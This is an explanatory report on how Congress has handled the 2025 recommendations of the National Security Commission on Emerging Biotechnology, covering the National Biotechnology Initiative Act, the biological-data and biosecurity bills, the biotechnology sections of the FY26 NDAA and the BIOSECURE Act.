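# What Congress did with the recommendations of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology

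## The Commission, its 2025 recommendations and the routes into law

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB, or the Commission) is a temporary advisory body in the US legislative branch. Congress created it to study biotechnology, the engineering of living things for use in medicine, farming, manufacturing and defense, and to advise on how the country can stay ahead of China in the field. *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), the Commission's main report, makes 49 recommendations to Congress. The Commission cannot carry out any of them itself, and most require Congress to pass a law, provide money, or both.

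### Origin, members and mandate

Congress set up the Commission in section 1091 of the fiscal year 2022 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025). Congress asked for a review of advances in biotechnology and of the investments required to meet US security and defense needs. The commissioners interpreted this mandate broadly, and only one of the six chapters in their 2025 report is mainly about the Department of Defense.

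The Commission has twelve seats. The party leaders of both chambers and the leaders of the two Armed Services Committees choose who fills them. Four commissioners are sitting members of Congress, two from each party:

- Senator Todd Young, Republican of Indiana, who has been chair since September 2024
- Senator Alex Padilla, Democrat of California
- Representative Stephanie Bice, Republican of Oklahoma
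- Representative Ro Khanna, Democrat of California

The others have backgrounds in industry, universities and government. They include the vice chair, Michelle Rozo, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. NSCEB listed eleven names on its website in September 2026, so one seat was apparently empty.

The legislators on the Commission can introduce its proposals themselves. On April 9, 2025, the day after the report came out, they introduced the National Biotechnology Initiative Act (NBIA), a bill to coordinate federal work on biotechnology.

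The Commission's authority expires on December 31, 2026. In the Commission's September 2026 newsletter, executive director Caitlin Frazer asked each supporter to think of one new thing they would do for the cause in 2027.

### What the 2025 report asked for

The commissioners argued that China made biotechnology a strategic priority twenty years ago and now leads in some areas. They said the United States has about three years to respond, after which it may never catch up. They saw dependence on China as part of the danger, citing a 2024 trade-group survey in which 79 percent of American biopharmaceutical companies relied on Chinese firms for at least some of their manufacturing. They proposed both speeding up American innovation and slowing China down.

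The 49 recommendations fall into six groups, one to a chapter:

1. National coordination, with a new White House office and senior biotechnology officials across the agencies.
2. Help for companies in getting products to market, through simpler regulation, public investment and shared factories, along with measures against Chinese trade practices.
3. Defense, including ethical principles, wider military use of biotechnology, and limits on what adversaries can obtain.
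4. Research, with biological data as a strategic resource, and safeguards against misuse.
5. The workforce, inside government and out, including trusted foreign talent.
6. Joint work with allies on markets, standards and security.

Each recommendation has a label made up of its chapter number, its theme number within the chapter and a letter. In 1.1a the Commission asked Congress to establish a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the Executive Office of the President, under a director whom the President would appoint. In 2.2a it asked for an Independence Investment Fund, run by a manager from outside government, that would invest public money in technology startups. In 2.5b it asked Congress to bar companies that work with national security agencies or the Department of Health and Human Services from using certain Chinese biotechnology suppliers.

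These recommendations require different things from Congress. A ban on suppliers needs a statute but hardly any money, while an investment fund cannot operate without money.

The Commission said its main recommendation was to spend at least $15 billion over five years, or about $3 billion a year. It warned that spending less could hold back American innovation and product development. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that only about $1.2 billion would go through the Defense Department's budget. More than nine-tenths would therefore go through other agencies' budgets, even though the defense bills turned out to be the easiest place to put biotechnology policy.

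The request was also somewhat out of date by the time Congress read it, because the research system that the $15 billion was meant to build on had begun to shrink. BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025) pointed out that the Commission had finished the report in 2024, before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in research grants to universities and pushed out a quarter of the Food and Drug Administration's staff.

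### How a recommendation takes effect

The textbook route is a stand-alone bill, which must pass both chambers by itself. A member introduces it, and the chamber refers it to the committee that handles its subject. Most bills get no further. The committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing and then whether to hold a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. The NBIA went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on April 9, 2025, and the committee held a hearing more than eleven months later, on March 19, 2026, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *National Biotechnology Initiative Act of 2025*. The Commission's proposals also fall under several committees because they concern health, energy, science, public lands, small business and diplomacy. A supportive chair in one of these areas can do little for a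 bill in another.

Attaching the text to a must-pass bill is often quicker. The NDAA is the usual choice, since Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. Before the report's release, Young told reporters he was cautiously optimistic about getting the recommendations into the 2026 defense policy and spending bills.

The NDAA can carry large pieces of other legislation. The fiscal year 2026 (FY26) act included an entire Coast Guard authorization act, according to the *Legislative Update* (2026) from USCGCPOA, a Coast Guard petty officers' association. The House passed the package by 312 votes to 112 on December 10, 2025. The Senate followed on December 17 by 77 to 20, according to the *CEO Innovation Policy Update* (2025) from MassBio, the Massachusetts biotechnology trade group, and President Trump signed it the next day. The biotechnology measures that Bloomberg Law's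 *Biotech Eyed as Key National Security Capability in Defense Law* (2026) identified in the act became law through those same votes. But a provision has to suit the bill that carries it. The Armed Services Committees write the NDAA, and they have more reason to accept a program for the Pentagon than one for high-school biology teachers.

Stand-alone bills do sometimes pass. In March 2026 the Senate voted unanimously, and the House by 345 to 41, to renew SBIR and STTR, two programs that fund research at small companies, according to BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association. NSCEB staff listed the bill in their March 2026 newsletter as reflecting recommendation 2.2d. But the vote is a poor guide to how Congress would vote on a new White House office, because the programs already existed, their funding had lapsed the previous October, and companies well outside biotechnology use them.

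Congress can create a program in law without funding it. An authorization creates or permits a program, while an appropriation provides the money for a given fiscal year, and different committees write the two. The Commission sometimes asked for both, as in recommendation 2.3a, where it asked Congress to "authorize and fund" a network of plants where companies could try out production at larger scale.

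Late budgets make this harder because a new program has no current funding level for a stopgap law to continue. The government is now running on such a law, which keeps most programs at about their current levels through December 11, 2026, as MassBio's *CEO Innovation Policy Update* (2026) reported.

The appropriations committees also write instructions to agencies in the report that accompanies each bill. Agencies usually follow this report language, partly because the same committees will decide their next budget, but it is not statute and a court would not normally enforce it. NSCEB's staff overstated its legal force in their August 2026 newsletter when they wrote that report language gets "the weight of law" once a bill passes out of committee.

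Such language can also use weak verbs. In recommendation 4.1a, the Commission asked Congress to authorize the Department of Energy to create a Web of Biological Data, a single place where researchers could find good data. The closest passage in the House health spending report for fiscal year 2027 (FY27) encourages the National Institutes of Health to assess whether linking biomedical datasets through public research tools would be feasible.

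Agencies can sometimes act without a new law. The Commission recommended a network of cloud laboratories, which are automated facilities that scientists operate remotely. A bill introduced in the House in March 2026 would direct the National Science Foundation to build such a network, and by August the foundation had announced $400 million for one.

The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then will die. Someone would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where it would get a new number and go back to committee. Many committees will have new chairs because Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, as AIRI (2026), an association of independent research institutes, noted. This may hurt the Commission's proposals less than most, because the bills it promotes have sponsors from both parties. But the Commission will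 have closed three days before the 119th Congress ends, so its staff will not be there to restart the work.

### The Commission's own count

The Commission keeps a running tally of its progress. *Shaping the Future of Biotechnology* (2026), its review of the previous year, reports that Congress had taken some action on 32 provisions reflecting the recommendations as of January 1, 2026. Of these, 21 had become law and NSCEB listed the other 11 as pending. Later figures come from the Commission's monthly newsletters.

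| Date of count | Recommendations with legislative action | Stand-alone bills introduced | Provisions in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2026 | – (32 provisions) | – | 21 |
| April 1, 2026 | 34 | 14 | 25 |
| May 1, 2026 | 35 | 21 | 26 |
| June 1, 2026 (June newsletter) | 35 | 27 | 26 |
| June 1, 2026 (July newsletter) | 36 | 29 | 26 |
| August 1, 2026 | 40 | 32 | 26 |

The table has two rows for June 1 because the staff published two sets of figures under that date, one in NSCEB's June 2026 newsletter and a higher one in the July 2026 newsletter. Someone probably updated the numbers in July and forgot to change the date. The September newsletter repeated the August 1 totals and added that the 26 provisions reflect 25 recommendations. The August figure for stand-alone bills is already too low because legislators have introduced more since August 1, including one on biomanufacturing on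 August 27 and bills to designate biotechnology as critical infrastructure, which NSCEB announced on September 24.

The last two columns show that the number of bills rose from 21 to 32 between the count in NSCEB's May 2026 newsletter and the one for August 1, while the number of provisions in law did not change. Introducing a bill takes a willing member and some staff time, whereas provisions tend to become law in groups, when a large package passes. The January figure of 21, for example, dates from two weeks after the President signed the FY26 NDAA.

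The tally should be treated with care for several reasons, the first being that the Commission both compiles it and advocates for the recommendations it counts. The Commission wrote the recommendations, publishes draft bills based on them, endorses the bills that members of Congress introduce, and looks for sponsors. Its June newsletter described the Senate version of the Independence Investment Fund Act as "still available for introduction". This is normal work for a body whose job is to get its advice adopted, but the same staff also decide whether a piece of legislation "reflects" a recommendation.

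The Commission also changed what it counted. In January it counted provisions with legislative action, but by May it was counting recommendations, so January's 32 provisions can't be compared directly with August's 40 recommendations. The two counts can differ widely. In April, 39 provisions and 14 stand-alone bills together reflected 34 recommendations. The September wording allows a clearer comparison: 25 of the 49 recommendations, about half, were at least partly reflected in law.

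The Commission sets a low bar for counting action on its recommendations. It counts only bipartisan action, but a bill introduced in a single chamber by one Republican and one Democrat is enough. A provision counts as a success if it reflects a recommendation "in full or in part", and the Commission's totals neither separate the two nor weight provisions by importance. In the House and Senate drafts of the FY27 NDAA, one provision would have the Pentagon award prizes for biotechnology research, and another would require an official to brief Congress on a project to make shelf-stable blood. If enacted, each could add one to the total, as could a provision creating the coordination office that the Commission wants in the White House.

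A law can also match a recommendation that had little influence on it. In September 2024, the House passed a version of the BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federal dealings with certain foreign biotechnology companies, seven months before the Commission published recommendation 2.5b on the same subject. The Commission supported the bill at the time, so it may deserve part of the credit, but the tally does not measure how much.

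None of the columns is in dollars, so the figures from January to August don't show how much of the $15 billion Congress had provided.

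## The National Biotechnology Initiative Act and other stand-alone bills

The NBIA would write into law the Commission's first recommendation, a biotechnology office in the White House. It would also cover recommendations on senior biotechnology officials in the agencies (1.2a), simpler regulation (2.1a) and work with allies (6.2a). The bill has had one hearing, shared with 40 other bills, and there is no record of a committee vote on it.

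### What the NBIA would create

The Act would require the President to run a National Biotechnology Initiative to coordinate work across 13 named agencies, from the Department of Agriculture to the Office of the US Trade Representative. According to NSCEB's fact sheet, *The National Biotechnology Initiative Act (NBIA)*, the President would have 180 days to establish the Initiative. In the text of S. 1387, that deadline applies to creating an interagency committee and the National Biotechnology Coordination Office (NBCO), and to appointing the office's director. The difference matters little because the Initiative could hardly start without them.

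The director would be the President's principal adviser on biotechnology, a post for which the bill does not require Senate confirmation. The director could hire staff, sign contracts, call the agencies together and coordinate their regulation of biotechnology products. The director's only role in budgets would be to advise the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews agencies' spending and rules. The agencies would keep their own money and legal powers, so a director without the President's support could probably achieve little.

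Each agency would name an official at the assistant secretary level to lead its biotechnology work and sit on the interagency committee. The NBCO director would co-chair the committee with two members, whom the committee would elect for staggered two-year terms.

The other deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law:

- **One year:** a public plan for simplifying regulation, and the first annual report to Congress, with an inventory of federal biotechnology activities and spending.
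- **540 days:** a single federal website on biotechnology.
- **Two years:** a national strategy, which the NBCO and the committee would renew at least every five years.
- **Three years:** the start of a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Its report would be due a year later.
- **Twenty years:** the end of the NBCO in its original form.

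The strategy may be the most useful of these documents for people who write budgets, because it would have to identify urgent work that no agency is doing and estimate its cost over five years.

The duties on regulation are more detailed. Several agencies can regulate the same biotechnology product, and a company may not know which to approach first. For each type of product, the NBCO would negotiate an agreement among the agencies on timelines, decision points, the data a company must supply and when one agency hands over to the next. If the NBCO and the committee could not agree in time, OMB would take over the negotiation and could recommend and oversee changes to rules or guidance. The bill does not define "in time". The NBCO would also coordinate lighter regulation for products that regulators already understand well, including those that could have arisen in nature or through conventional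 breeding.

The agencies would build and maintain databases of biological data, possibly with a central access hub. The NBCO would coordinate common standards so that researchers could combine datasets and use them in artificial intelligence (AI). The national strategy would have to include an inventory of every federal database that holds biological data. The NBCO would also recommend security measures for access to the data and for sharing agreements with other countries.

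The bill authorizes $132 million over five years through the National Science Foundation: $22 million for fiscal year 2026, $35 million for 2027 and $25 million for each of the next three years. The money would pay for staff, office space and other running costs. The bill authorizes nothing for the research, databases and test facilities that agencies would be asked to support. The total is less than 1 percent of the Commission's $15 billion request. Fiscal year 2026 is already over, so unless Congress changes the dates, only $110 million of the authorization is still usable, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

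### Its course through Congress

The House referred Bice's version of the bill, H.R. 2756, to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, which has the lead, and to four others: Foreign Affairs, Agriculture, Energy and Commerce, and Education and Workforce. GovInfo, the federal government's publications site, listed no further action as of February 2026.

The bill slowly gained cosponsors in the House, reaching 16 by February 2026 and 18 by May, when NSCEB listed them in its newsletter. Twelve were Democrats and six were Republicans, including the delegate from Guam. In the Senate, Young and Padilla were still its only sponsors. They also backed a bill on collecting genetic data from public lands, which had eight Senate sponsors when it was introduced.

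The Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) showed some interest in the subject. It held a general hearing on the future of biotechnology on October 29, 2025. FABBS's *Senate HELP Committee Recognizes Urgent Need to Address U.S. Biotechnology Innovation* (2025) reported that members and witnesses described the field as a driver of national security and economic growth as well as health care. The hearing on the NBIA itself, on March 19, 2026, was a much smaller step than the phrase "hearings held" suggests. According to the tracking site CongressDocket, it was a "Member Day" on 41 bills, on subjects as varied as prostate cancer screening, child care wages and college admissions for the children of alumni. In opening remarks that appear to come from that day, the Senate HELP Committee's *Chairman Cassidy Delivers Remarks During Hearing on Members’ Legislative Efforts*,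 Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana highlighted bills on dyslexia, college costs and retirement savings but did not mention biotechnology.

The March hearing is the latest action The Lobby lists for the Senate bill. No headline in NSCEB's *Latest Work*, the Commission's list of releases up to November 4, 2026, announces later action on it. Bice also filed the NBIA as an amendment to the FY27 NDAA, which would have let the bill skip the committees.

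HELP may be an awkward committee to handle the bill. The NBCO would send its annual reports and strategies to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, so HELP members would be spending time on an office that another committee would oversee.

### The case for the NBIA and the objections to it

The sponsors' main argument is that nobody is in charge of federal biotechnology work. In its fact sheet, NSCEB described this work as a "jumble" of strategies, investments and committees, with research, regulation and workforce policy handled separately. NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Congressional Commissioners Introduce Bill* (2025) contains statements supporting the bill from each of the four congressional commissioners. Young said the bill would make agencies work together more efficiently. Padilla stressed that the cooperation would last. That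 is a reason to create the office by statute, because a later president can close one that rests only on an executive order. Bice emphasized simpler regulation and a larger role for private industry.

A week after the bill's introduction, the American Society for Microbiology, which represents more than 37,000 scientists, thanked the sponsors in a letter, *ASM Applauds Introduced Biotechnology Legislation* (2025). In March 2026 the House BIOTech Caucus included the NBIA in its first set of endorsements, but Bice co-chairs the caucus, so the endorsement is weak evidence of support beyond the bill's existing backers.

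Nobody seems to have campaigned publicly against the bill. Doubts about it come mostly from its own text and from existing laws and offices.

One objection is that Washington does not need another office. The sponsors can answer that the NBCO would cost little, that GAO would review it and that it would not be permanent. The last safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because the NBCO would keep the staff and money it needed to continue as the Initiative's secretariat after it wound down at 20 years. NSCEB's fact sheet says the whole Initiative would wind down then, but the bill applies this only to the NBCO.

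The bill's overlap with existing law is a more serious problem. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 included parts of an earlier bill, the Bioeconomy Research and Development Act, under which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) was to lead an interagency committee on engineering biology. The NBIA does not repeal these provisions or mention OSTP. Its definitions refer to a "section 10403", although the bill has only six sections. The reference looks like a leftover from the 2022 act, where the research provisions have five-digit section numbers.

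The earlier effort was mainly about research, whereas the NBCO would also deal with regulation, trade, foreign investment and intelligence. That is a fair reason for wanting a broader office, but it does not settle which office would prevail when the two disagreed about research. Congress could settle that with a few lines of text.

People who worry about safety may object to the promise of lighter regulation, since a product that could have arisen in nature can still be harmful. The bill does require agencies to keep regulation consistent and in proportion to risk, and to work on biosafety and biosecurity. The opposite worry, that the NBCO would change too little, seems stronger, because agencies regulate under separate statutes that neither the NBCO nor OMB could rewrite. The Commission's later work supports this worry too, since a series on the future of biotechnology regulation in NSCEB's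 *Discussion papers* offers 83 further policy options, 30 for the government as a whole and 53 for plants, animals, microorganisms and medical products. The NBIA would give officials a way to negotiate over such options, but they would still have to make most of the hard choices.

Congress has considered the idea before, in the Biotechnology Oversight Coordination Act, a narrower bill that the Commission announced in 2024. According to JD Supra's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces Introduction of Agricultural Bills*, that bill, which also did not become law, would have put coordination between the regulators into statute for the first time in almost 40 years of US biotechnology regulation.

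### Agriculture and the farm bill

Young and Padilla introduced six agricultural bills on September 3, 2025, three each, and the Commission endorsed all six. *Young, Padilla Introduce Bills on Intersection of Biotech, Agriculture, and National Security* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2025) describes what each bill would do.

Young's Synthetic Biology Advancement Act would set up a National Synthetic Biology Center to speed up innovation in food and farming. The National Biotechnology Safety Act would have the National Science Foundation fund research on the safety of organisms made with biotechnology. The research would address the safety worry about the NBIA more directly than the NBIA does, because better evidence about a type of organism would make it easier for regulators to justify a shorter review. Young's third bill would renew and strengthen a Department of Agriculture (USDA) program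 that supports the market for products made from biological materials.

Padilla's Agriculture and National Security Act would create an Assistant Secretary of Agriculture for National Security to find and reduce threats to the food supply. Padilla also proposed an office to coordinate biotechnology policy inside USDA and an independent foundation to help companies with regulation and access to markets.

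Members introduced versions of the USDA policy office and the synthetic biology center in 2024, but neither passed, and both had to be reintroduced in the new Congress. The National Biotechnology Safety Act, S. 2697, went to committee the day it was introduced, and LegiPlex's tracking page, *National Biotechnology Safety Act*, lists no later step and no House companion.

The sponsors planned to pass the six bills together as part of the next farm bill, the large law on agriculture and food programs that Congress is supposed to renew about every five years. There is little sign that the plan worked. The Commission's staff regularly announce biotechnology provisions in defense, intelligence and spending bills, but no headline in their list of releases up to November 4, 2026 reports one in a farm bill. This is only indirect evidence, because a small provision could have gone into a draft without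 its own release.

At least one of the proposals, the Agriculture and National Security Act, has since been filed as an amendment to the FY27 NDAA. NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process* lists the amendment as Khanna's. There the Commission describes the post as a Senior Advisor, a less powerful position than an assistant secretary. It labels the idea an "additional consideration", so the bill does not correspond to any of the 49 numbered recommendations.

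### Biological data

Most of the newer bills deal with data. Four cover successive steps in getting data from living things into a form researchers can use on a computer.

America's Living Library Act (H.R. 7832 and S. 4023), from March 2026, would have the Department of the Interior collect, catalog and sequence the genomes of animals, plants, fungi and microbes on public lands. NSCEB's newsletter that month cited the PCR test as an example of what such organisms have already made possible. The bill began with eight Senate sponsors, five Republicans and three Democrats, including both senators from Montana. Its appeal in states with a lot of public land may explain why it attracted more senators than the proposal for a White House office did.

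The SCALE Biology Act (H.R. 8981) would create a research program on biological measurement at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so that laboratories could compare their results. The AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act (H.R. 7907 and S. 4069) would have NIST lead the development of standards that make biological data suitable for training AI models. Under the same bill, scientists doing certain federally funded research would have to meet minimum requirements.

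The Web of Biological Data Act (H.R. 9307 and S. 4770) covers access to biological data and is the closest match to recommendation 4.1a. Four senators and two representatives introduced it on June 11, 2026. The Secretary of Energy would choose a national laboratory to build a single point of entry to biological datasets, starting with a pilot on a few types of data. NSCEB's *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026) gives the laboratory one year for the pilot, while *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026), from Senator Todd Young's office, gives two. Both allow five years for the full system.

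A single entry point would save researchers time, but it could also attract people who want to steal the data. The sponsors say the bill would preserve existing privacy protections, and the laboratory would have to test cybersecurity safeguards during the pilot. Supporters include Indiana University, the think tank Institute for Progress, and FutureHouse, which builds AI for scientific research.

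The American Genetic Privacy Act (H.R. 2286), introduced before the Commission published its report, would prohibit the disclosure of certain genetic information to China. The Congressional Research Service noted that the bill could partly meet recommendation 4.2, on preventing China from obtaining sensitive American data.

In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs, endorsed five bills that reflect the Commission's recommendations, NSCEB reported in August. The five were the four data bills above and the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act; the NBIA was not among them. Both companies belong to Google's parent, Alphabet. Their support is evidence that leading developers of AI for biology want better public data, though they would also be among the main beneficiaries.

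The Commission's March and August newsletters report that these data bills were introduced but mention no committee votes on them. If all the bills passed without the NBIA, the Energy Department, the Interior Department and NIST would each have a new data program, but no office would be specifically responsible for coordinating them.

### Security

The Biodefense Diplomacy Enhancement Act (H.R. 7653) advanced further in Congress than the NBIA. It would direct the Secretary of State to improve cooperation with other countries on biodefense, biosecurity and biotechnology. By the end of March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it and sent it to the full House for a vote. The bill is modest in scope, since it concerns only one department and creates no White House office. NSCEB counts it as only a partial match for two recommendations, 6.1e and 6.2b.

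NSCEB listed no House companion to the Senate's Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) when it reported that Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs had endorsed the bill. On September 16, 2026, the House Science Committee's investigations and oversight subcommittee held a hearing on the general subject, *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity* (2026). It heard three witnesses, from the American Enterprise Institute, the Hoover Institution and Johns Hopkins University, and did not mark up any bill.

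Eight days later, members of both parties proposed stronger protection for the biotechnology industry. Starks (2026) pointed out in *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA* that biotechnology has no critical infrastructure designation of its own. Assets with this designation get special attention from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) because the country depends on them. One proposal would cover biotechnology and biomanufacturing facilities, and the other would cover systems that hold genetic data. Both reflect recommendation 2.4a. The sponsors left themselves little time, since an election was near and the Congress would end in just over three months.

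### Drafts without a sponsor

The Commission has written bills for some of its recommendations that no member of Congress has introduced yet. It began publishing these discussion drafts in the summer of 2026. NSCEB's *Legislative Drafts* contains three, all from the workforce chapter.

Two of the stand-alone bills address recommendation 5.1c, that Congress should have accurate, timely and nonpartisan advice on science and technology. The Tech CONNECT Act would create an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor. The Tech FUTURES Act would write into law the science and technology office that GAO already has. The second bill looks easier to pass because it needs no new institution, but it would change less because GAO can continue that work without it.

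The third draft, NSCEB's *National Security Biotechnology Workforce Act* (2026), would carry out recommendation 5.1a. It would have the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring and training policy, set up a yearly biotechnology training program at each appropriate agency for employees the agency designates.

The three drafts cover only two of the Commission's 49 recommendations. By the Commission's count, nine recommendations had received no bipartisan legislative action as of August 1, 2026, so at least seven had neither bipartisan action nor a published draft.

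## Provisions carried in the defense authorization acts

The FY26 NDAA put more of the Commission's recommendations into law than all the stand-alone bills combined. *Biotechnology in the FY 2026 NDAA* (Giordano, 2025) counted 17 new biotechnology provisions in the act. These are probably most of the 21 that NSCEB reported as law at the start of 2026.

### Why the defense bill worked

The NDAA was attractive because it has passed every year. It also helped that Khanna, a member of the Commission, is the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services subcommittee for cyber and innovative technologies. That subcommittee passed four of the biotechnology provisions in the House's FY26 bill as amendments, according to Breaking Defense's *Biotech boosters win big in both HASC, SASC defense policy bills* (the initials stand for the House and Senate Armed Services Committees).

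The Pentagon is also interested in using microbes to make anti-corrosion coatings, explosives and other chemicals that now come from petrochemical plants. This gave committee members a military reason to support the provisions, whatever they thought of the Commission's wider program.

After the House committee's vote in July 2025, Khanna said that much work remained, particularly on matters handled by other committees.

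### From committee to signature

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its FY26 bill on July 9, 2025, by 26 votes to 1, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. The House committee approved its version the following week. Breaking Defense counted at least eight significant biotechnology provisions in the House bill and at least four in the Senate bill. Both bills included provisions for a defense biotechnology strategy and for ethics guidelines. Only the Senate version would have created a Biotechnology Management Office.

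The two committees released a 3,086-page compromise on December 7 (McKenzie, *What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science*, 2025). Three days later the House took it up under a closed rule, which barred floor amendments. A motion to send it back to committee failed 209 to 216 (Bill Sponsor, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, 2025), and the House then passed it. The Senate accepted the text unchanged, and it became law on December 18. The negotiators had therefore settled the biotechnology provisions before most members saw the final bill.

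McKenzie reported that the compromise dropped a House provision that would have required the Pentagon to prioritize university partnerships in biotechnology, artificial intelligence and hypersonics. The accompanying explanatory statement only expressed support for such partnerships. The negotiators also cut quarterly reports to Congress on critical-technology research awards that the Pentagon had terminated.

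### What the Pentagon must do

The main biotechnology provisions are sections 241 to 248. Schwartz's *The FY 2026 NDAA* (2026) lists deadlines for several of them, but others allow the Pentagon to act without requiring it to.

Section 242 gave the Pentagon 120 days, until April 17, 2026, to establish the Biotechnology Management Office. The office reports to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, and its duties include carrying out the defense biotechnology strategy and updating policies. A stand-alone bill on the same subject, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 6664* (2025), would have an existing Pentagon official with biotechnology experience lead the office and would close it on September 30, 2030. The enacted wording of Section 242 may differ.

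The office fits the Commission's request for senior biotechnology officials across the agencies (1.2a). But Congress gave it no new funding stream, as McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) notes, so it must rely on existing research money.

It is unclear whether the office opened on time. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee directed another Pentagon office to work with it on a briefing, which suggests that the committee expected it to be operating. The Pentagon has also named Gary Vora, a former Navy biotechnology scientist, to a separate job as its senior official for biomanufacturing, one of its six critical technology areas. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, had announced a plan to cut the list of areas from 14 to six. Biomanufacturing stayed on the shorter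 list, so the Pentagon's leaders apparently consider at least this part of biotechnology important.

Section 246 required a defense biotechnology strategy by June 1, 2026. The strategy must cover the Pentagon's role in promoting biomanufacturing, the use of biotechnology in wargames, and advance market commitments (promises to buy a product if a company succeeds in making it). These topics come from the Commission's chapter on defense.

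The negotiators weakened one part of the strategy. The Senate committee's version called for a plan to launch one or more research "grand challenges" aimed at making biotechnology predictable to engineer, according to NSCEB's *SASC Recognizes Importance of Biotechnology in Shaping Conventional Warfare* (2025). The final act requires the Pentagon only to assess the benefits of such a competition, according to the Association of American Universities' summary, *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*.

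It is also unclear whether the committees received the strategy by June 1. NSCEB published releases on the next year's House and Senate defense bills on June 8 and June 19, and neither mentions a completed strategy.

Section 241, one of three sections on manufacturing, lets the Pentagon spend research funds on a network of bioindustrial manufacturing facilities that Congress authorized in the FY23 NDAA. The funds can pay for designing and building facilities, according to *Biotech policy is getting attention on the Hill* (2025). The section is close to recommendation 2.3a, on plants where companies can test production at larger scale, but it covers only the Pentagon's network.

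Section 243 authorizes a program of awards to build, upgrade or retool facilities that make critical products at commercial scale. The Pentagon has until December 18, 2026, to create the program but is not required to do so. Section 244 lets the Pentagon set up another program to help its own laboratories develop biotechnology and pass it on to the military services. Both sections fit the Commission's aim of wider military use of biotechnology.

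Under Section 245, which is firmer, the Pentagon must require by December 18, 2026, that biological data from research it funds be collected in a form suitable for advanced computational analysis, including AI. It must consult the private sector to avoid making the rules "overly burdensome". The section applies the Commission's idea of data as a strategic resource (theme 4.1) to only one department, so a university laboratory funded only by the National Institutes of Health would not have to follow the rules.

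Section 247 covers the ethical and responsible development and use of biotechnology, another subject of the Commission's defense chapter. The Senate committee's version required the Secretary of Defense to develop guidelines and policies for the department and the armed forces. Schwartz lists no deadline for the enacted section. Giordano argued that existing agreements, including the Biological Weapons Convention, do not adequately address current and near-term biotechnology, and recommended formal advisory bodies on the ethical and legal limits of its use. If existing agreements are inadequate, the guidelines would have to do more than restate existing law.

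Section 248 requires guidance for companies on how to show that a biobased product meets military needs. Military specifications often prescribe traditional manufacturing processes, which can exclude a biological substitute even if it performs as well. Guidance on testing helps only if the specification allows a substitute. The Senate committee seems to think the problem remains, because in its FY27 report it asks the head of GAO to assess whether military specifications put biotechnology products at a disadvantage.

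The act also includes the yearly intelligence authorization. Section 6611 required five intelligence offices, including the CIA and the FBI, to name senior biotechnology officials within 90 days, which again matches recommendation 1.2a. Other sections call for a plan to share intelligence on biotechnology threats from foreign adversaries and for a National Intelligence Estimate of China's advances in the field.

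Shortly before the House vote, BioCentury's *Defense bill's China, biotech research provisions likely to have limited impact* (2025) predicted that the act would do little to reshape dealings with Chinese firms or speed up the commercialization of Pentagon research. The act's text supports the second prediction, since the manufacturing sections mostly grant permission rather than impose requirements. The office and the data rules look more likely to last, because the Pentagon has to create them.

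### The BIOSECURE Act

Section 851 contains the BIOSECURE Act, although the final text no longer uses that name. It bars federal agencies from buying biotechnology equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern". It also bars contractors and grant recipients from using these companies' products on federal contracts or grants, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

Congress began working on the measure before the Commission's report. Negotiators put it in the near-final FY25 NDAA but cut it at the last minute, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). It failed partly because of concerns that the companies it targeted would not get due process. Senator Bill Hagerty revived it in July 2025 by proposing an amendment to the Senate's FY26 NDAA.

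Earlier versions of the BIOSECURE Act named particular companies, but the enacted law sets up a process for choosing them. Goodwin's *Final FY 2026 NDAA Includes BIOSECURE Act Provisions* (2025) explains this process. The law covers biotechnology companies on the Pentagon's existing list of Chinese military companies (the 1260H list). OMB can add others that are under a foreign adversary's control and pose a national security risk, for example through military ties or the handling of sensitive genetic data. The ban can also cover subsidiaries, parents and successors that meet the same criteria.

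A company that OMB designates must receive the criteria and, where security allows, the information behind the decision. The company then has 90 days to object. This partly addresses the earlier complaint about due process, but the Pentagon does not have to notify companies before putting them on the 1260H list.

The ban takes effect only after several steps. If officials use all the time the law allows, the dates are roughly:

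- December 18, 2026: OMB publishes its first list of companies.
- June 2027: OMB issues guidance on how to apply the law.
- June 2028: regulators revise the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing.
- August or September 2028: the prohibitions begin, 60 days after the revision for companies on the 1260H list and 90 days for the rest.

On this schedule, the ban would start after the three years that the Commission said the United States had to respond to China. Some of the restrictions on contractors also do not apply, for five years after the rule change, to equipment and services under agreements made before the ban takes effect. This exemption avoids sudden disruption to drug supplies, but it also gives companies a reason to sign long contracts with Chinese suppliers before the ban starts.

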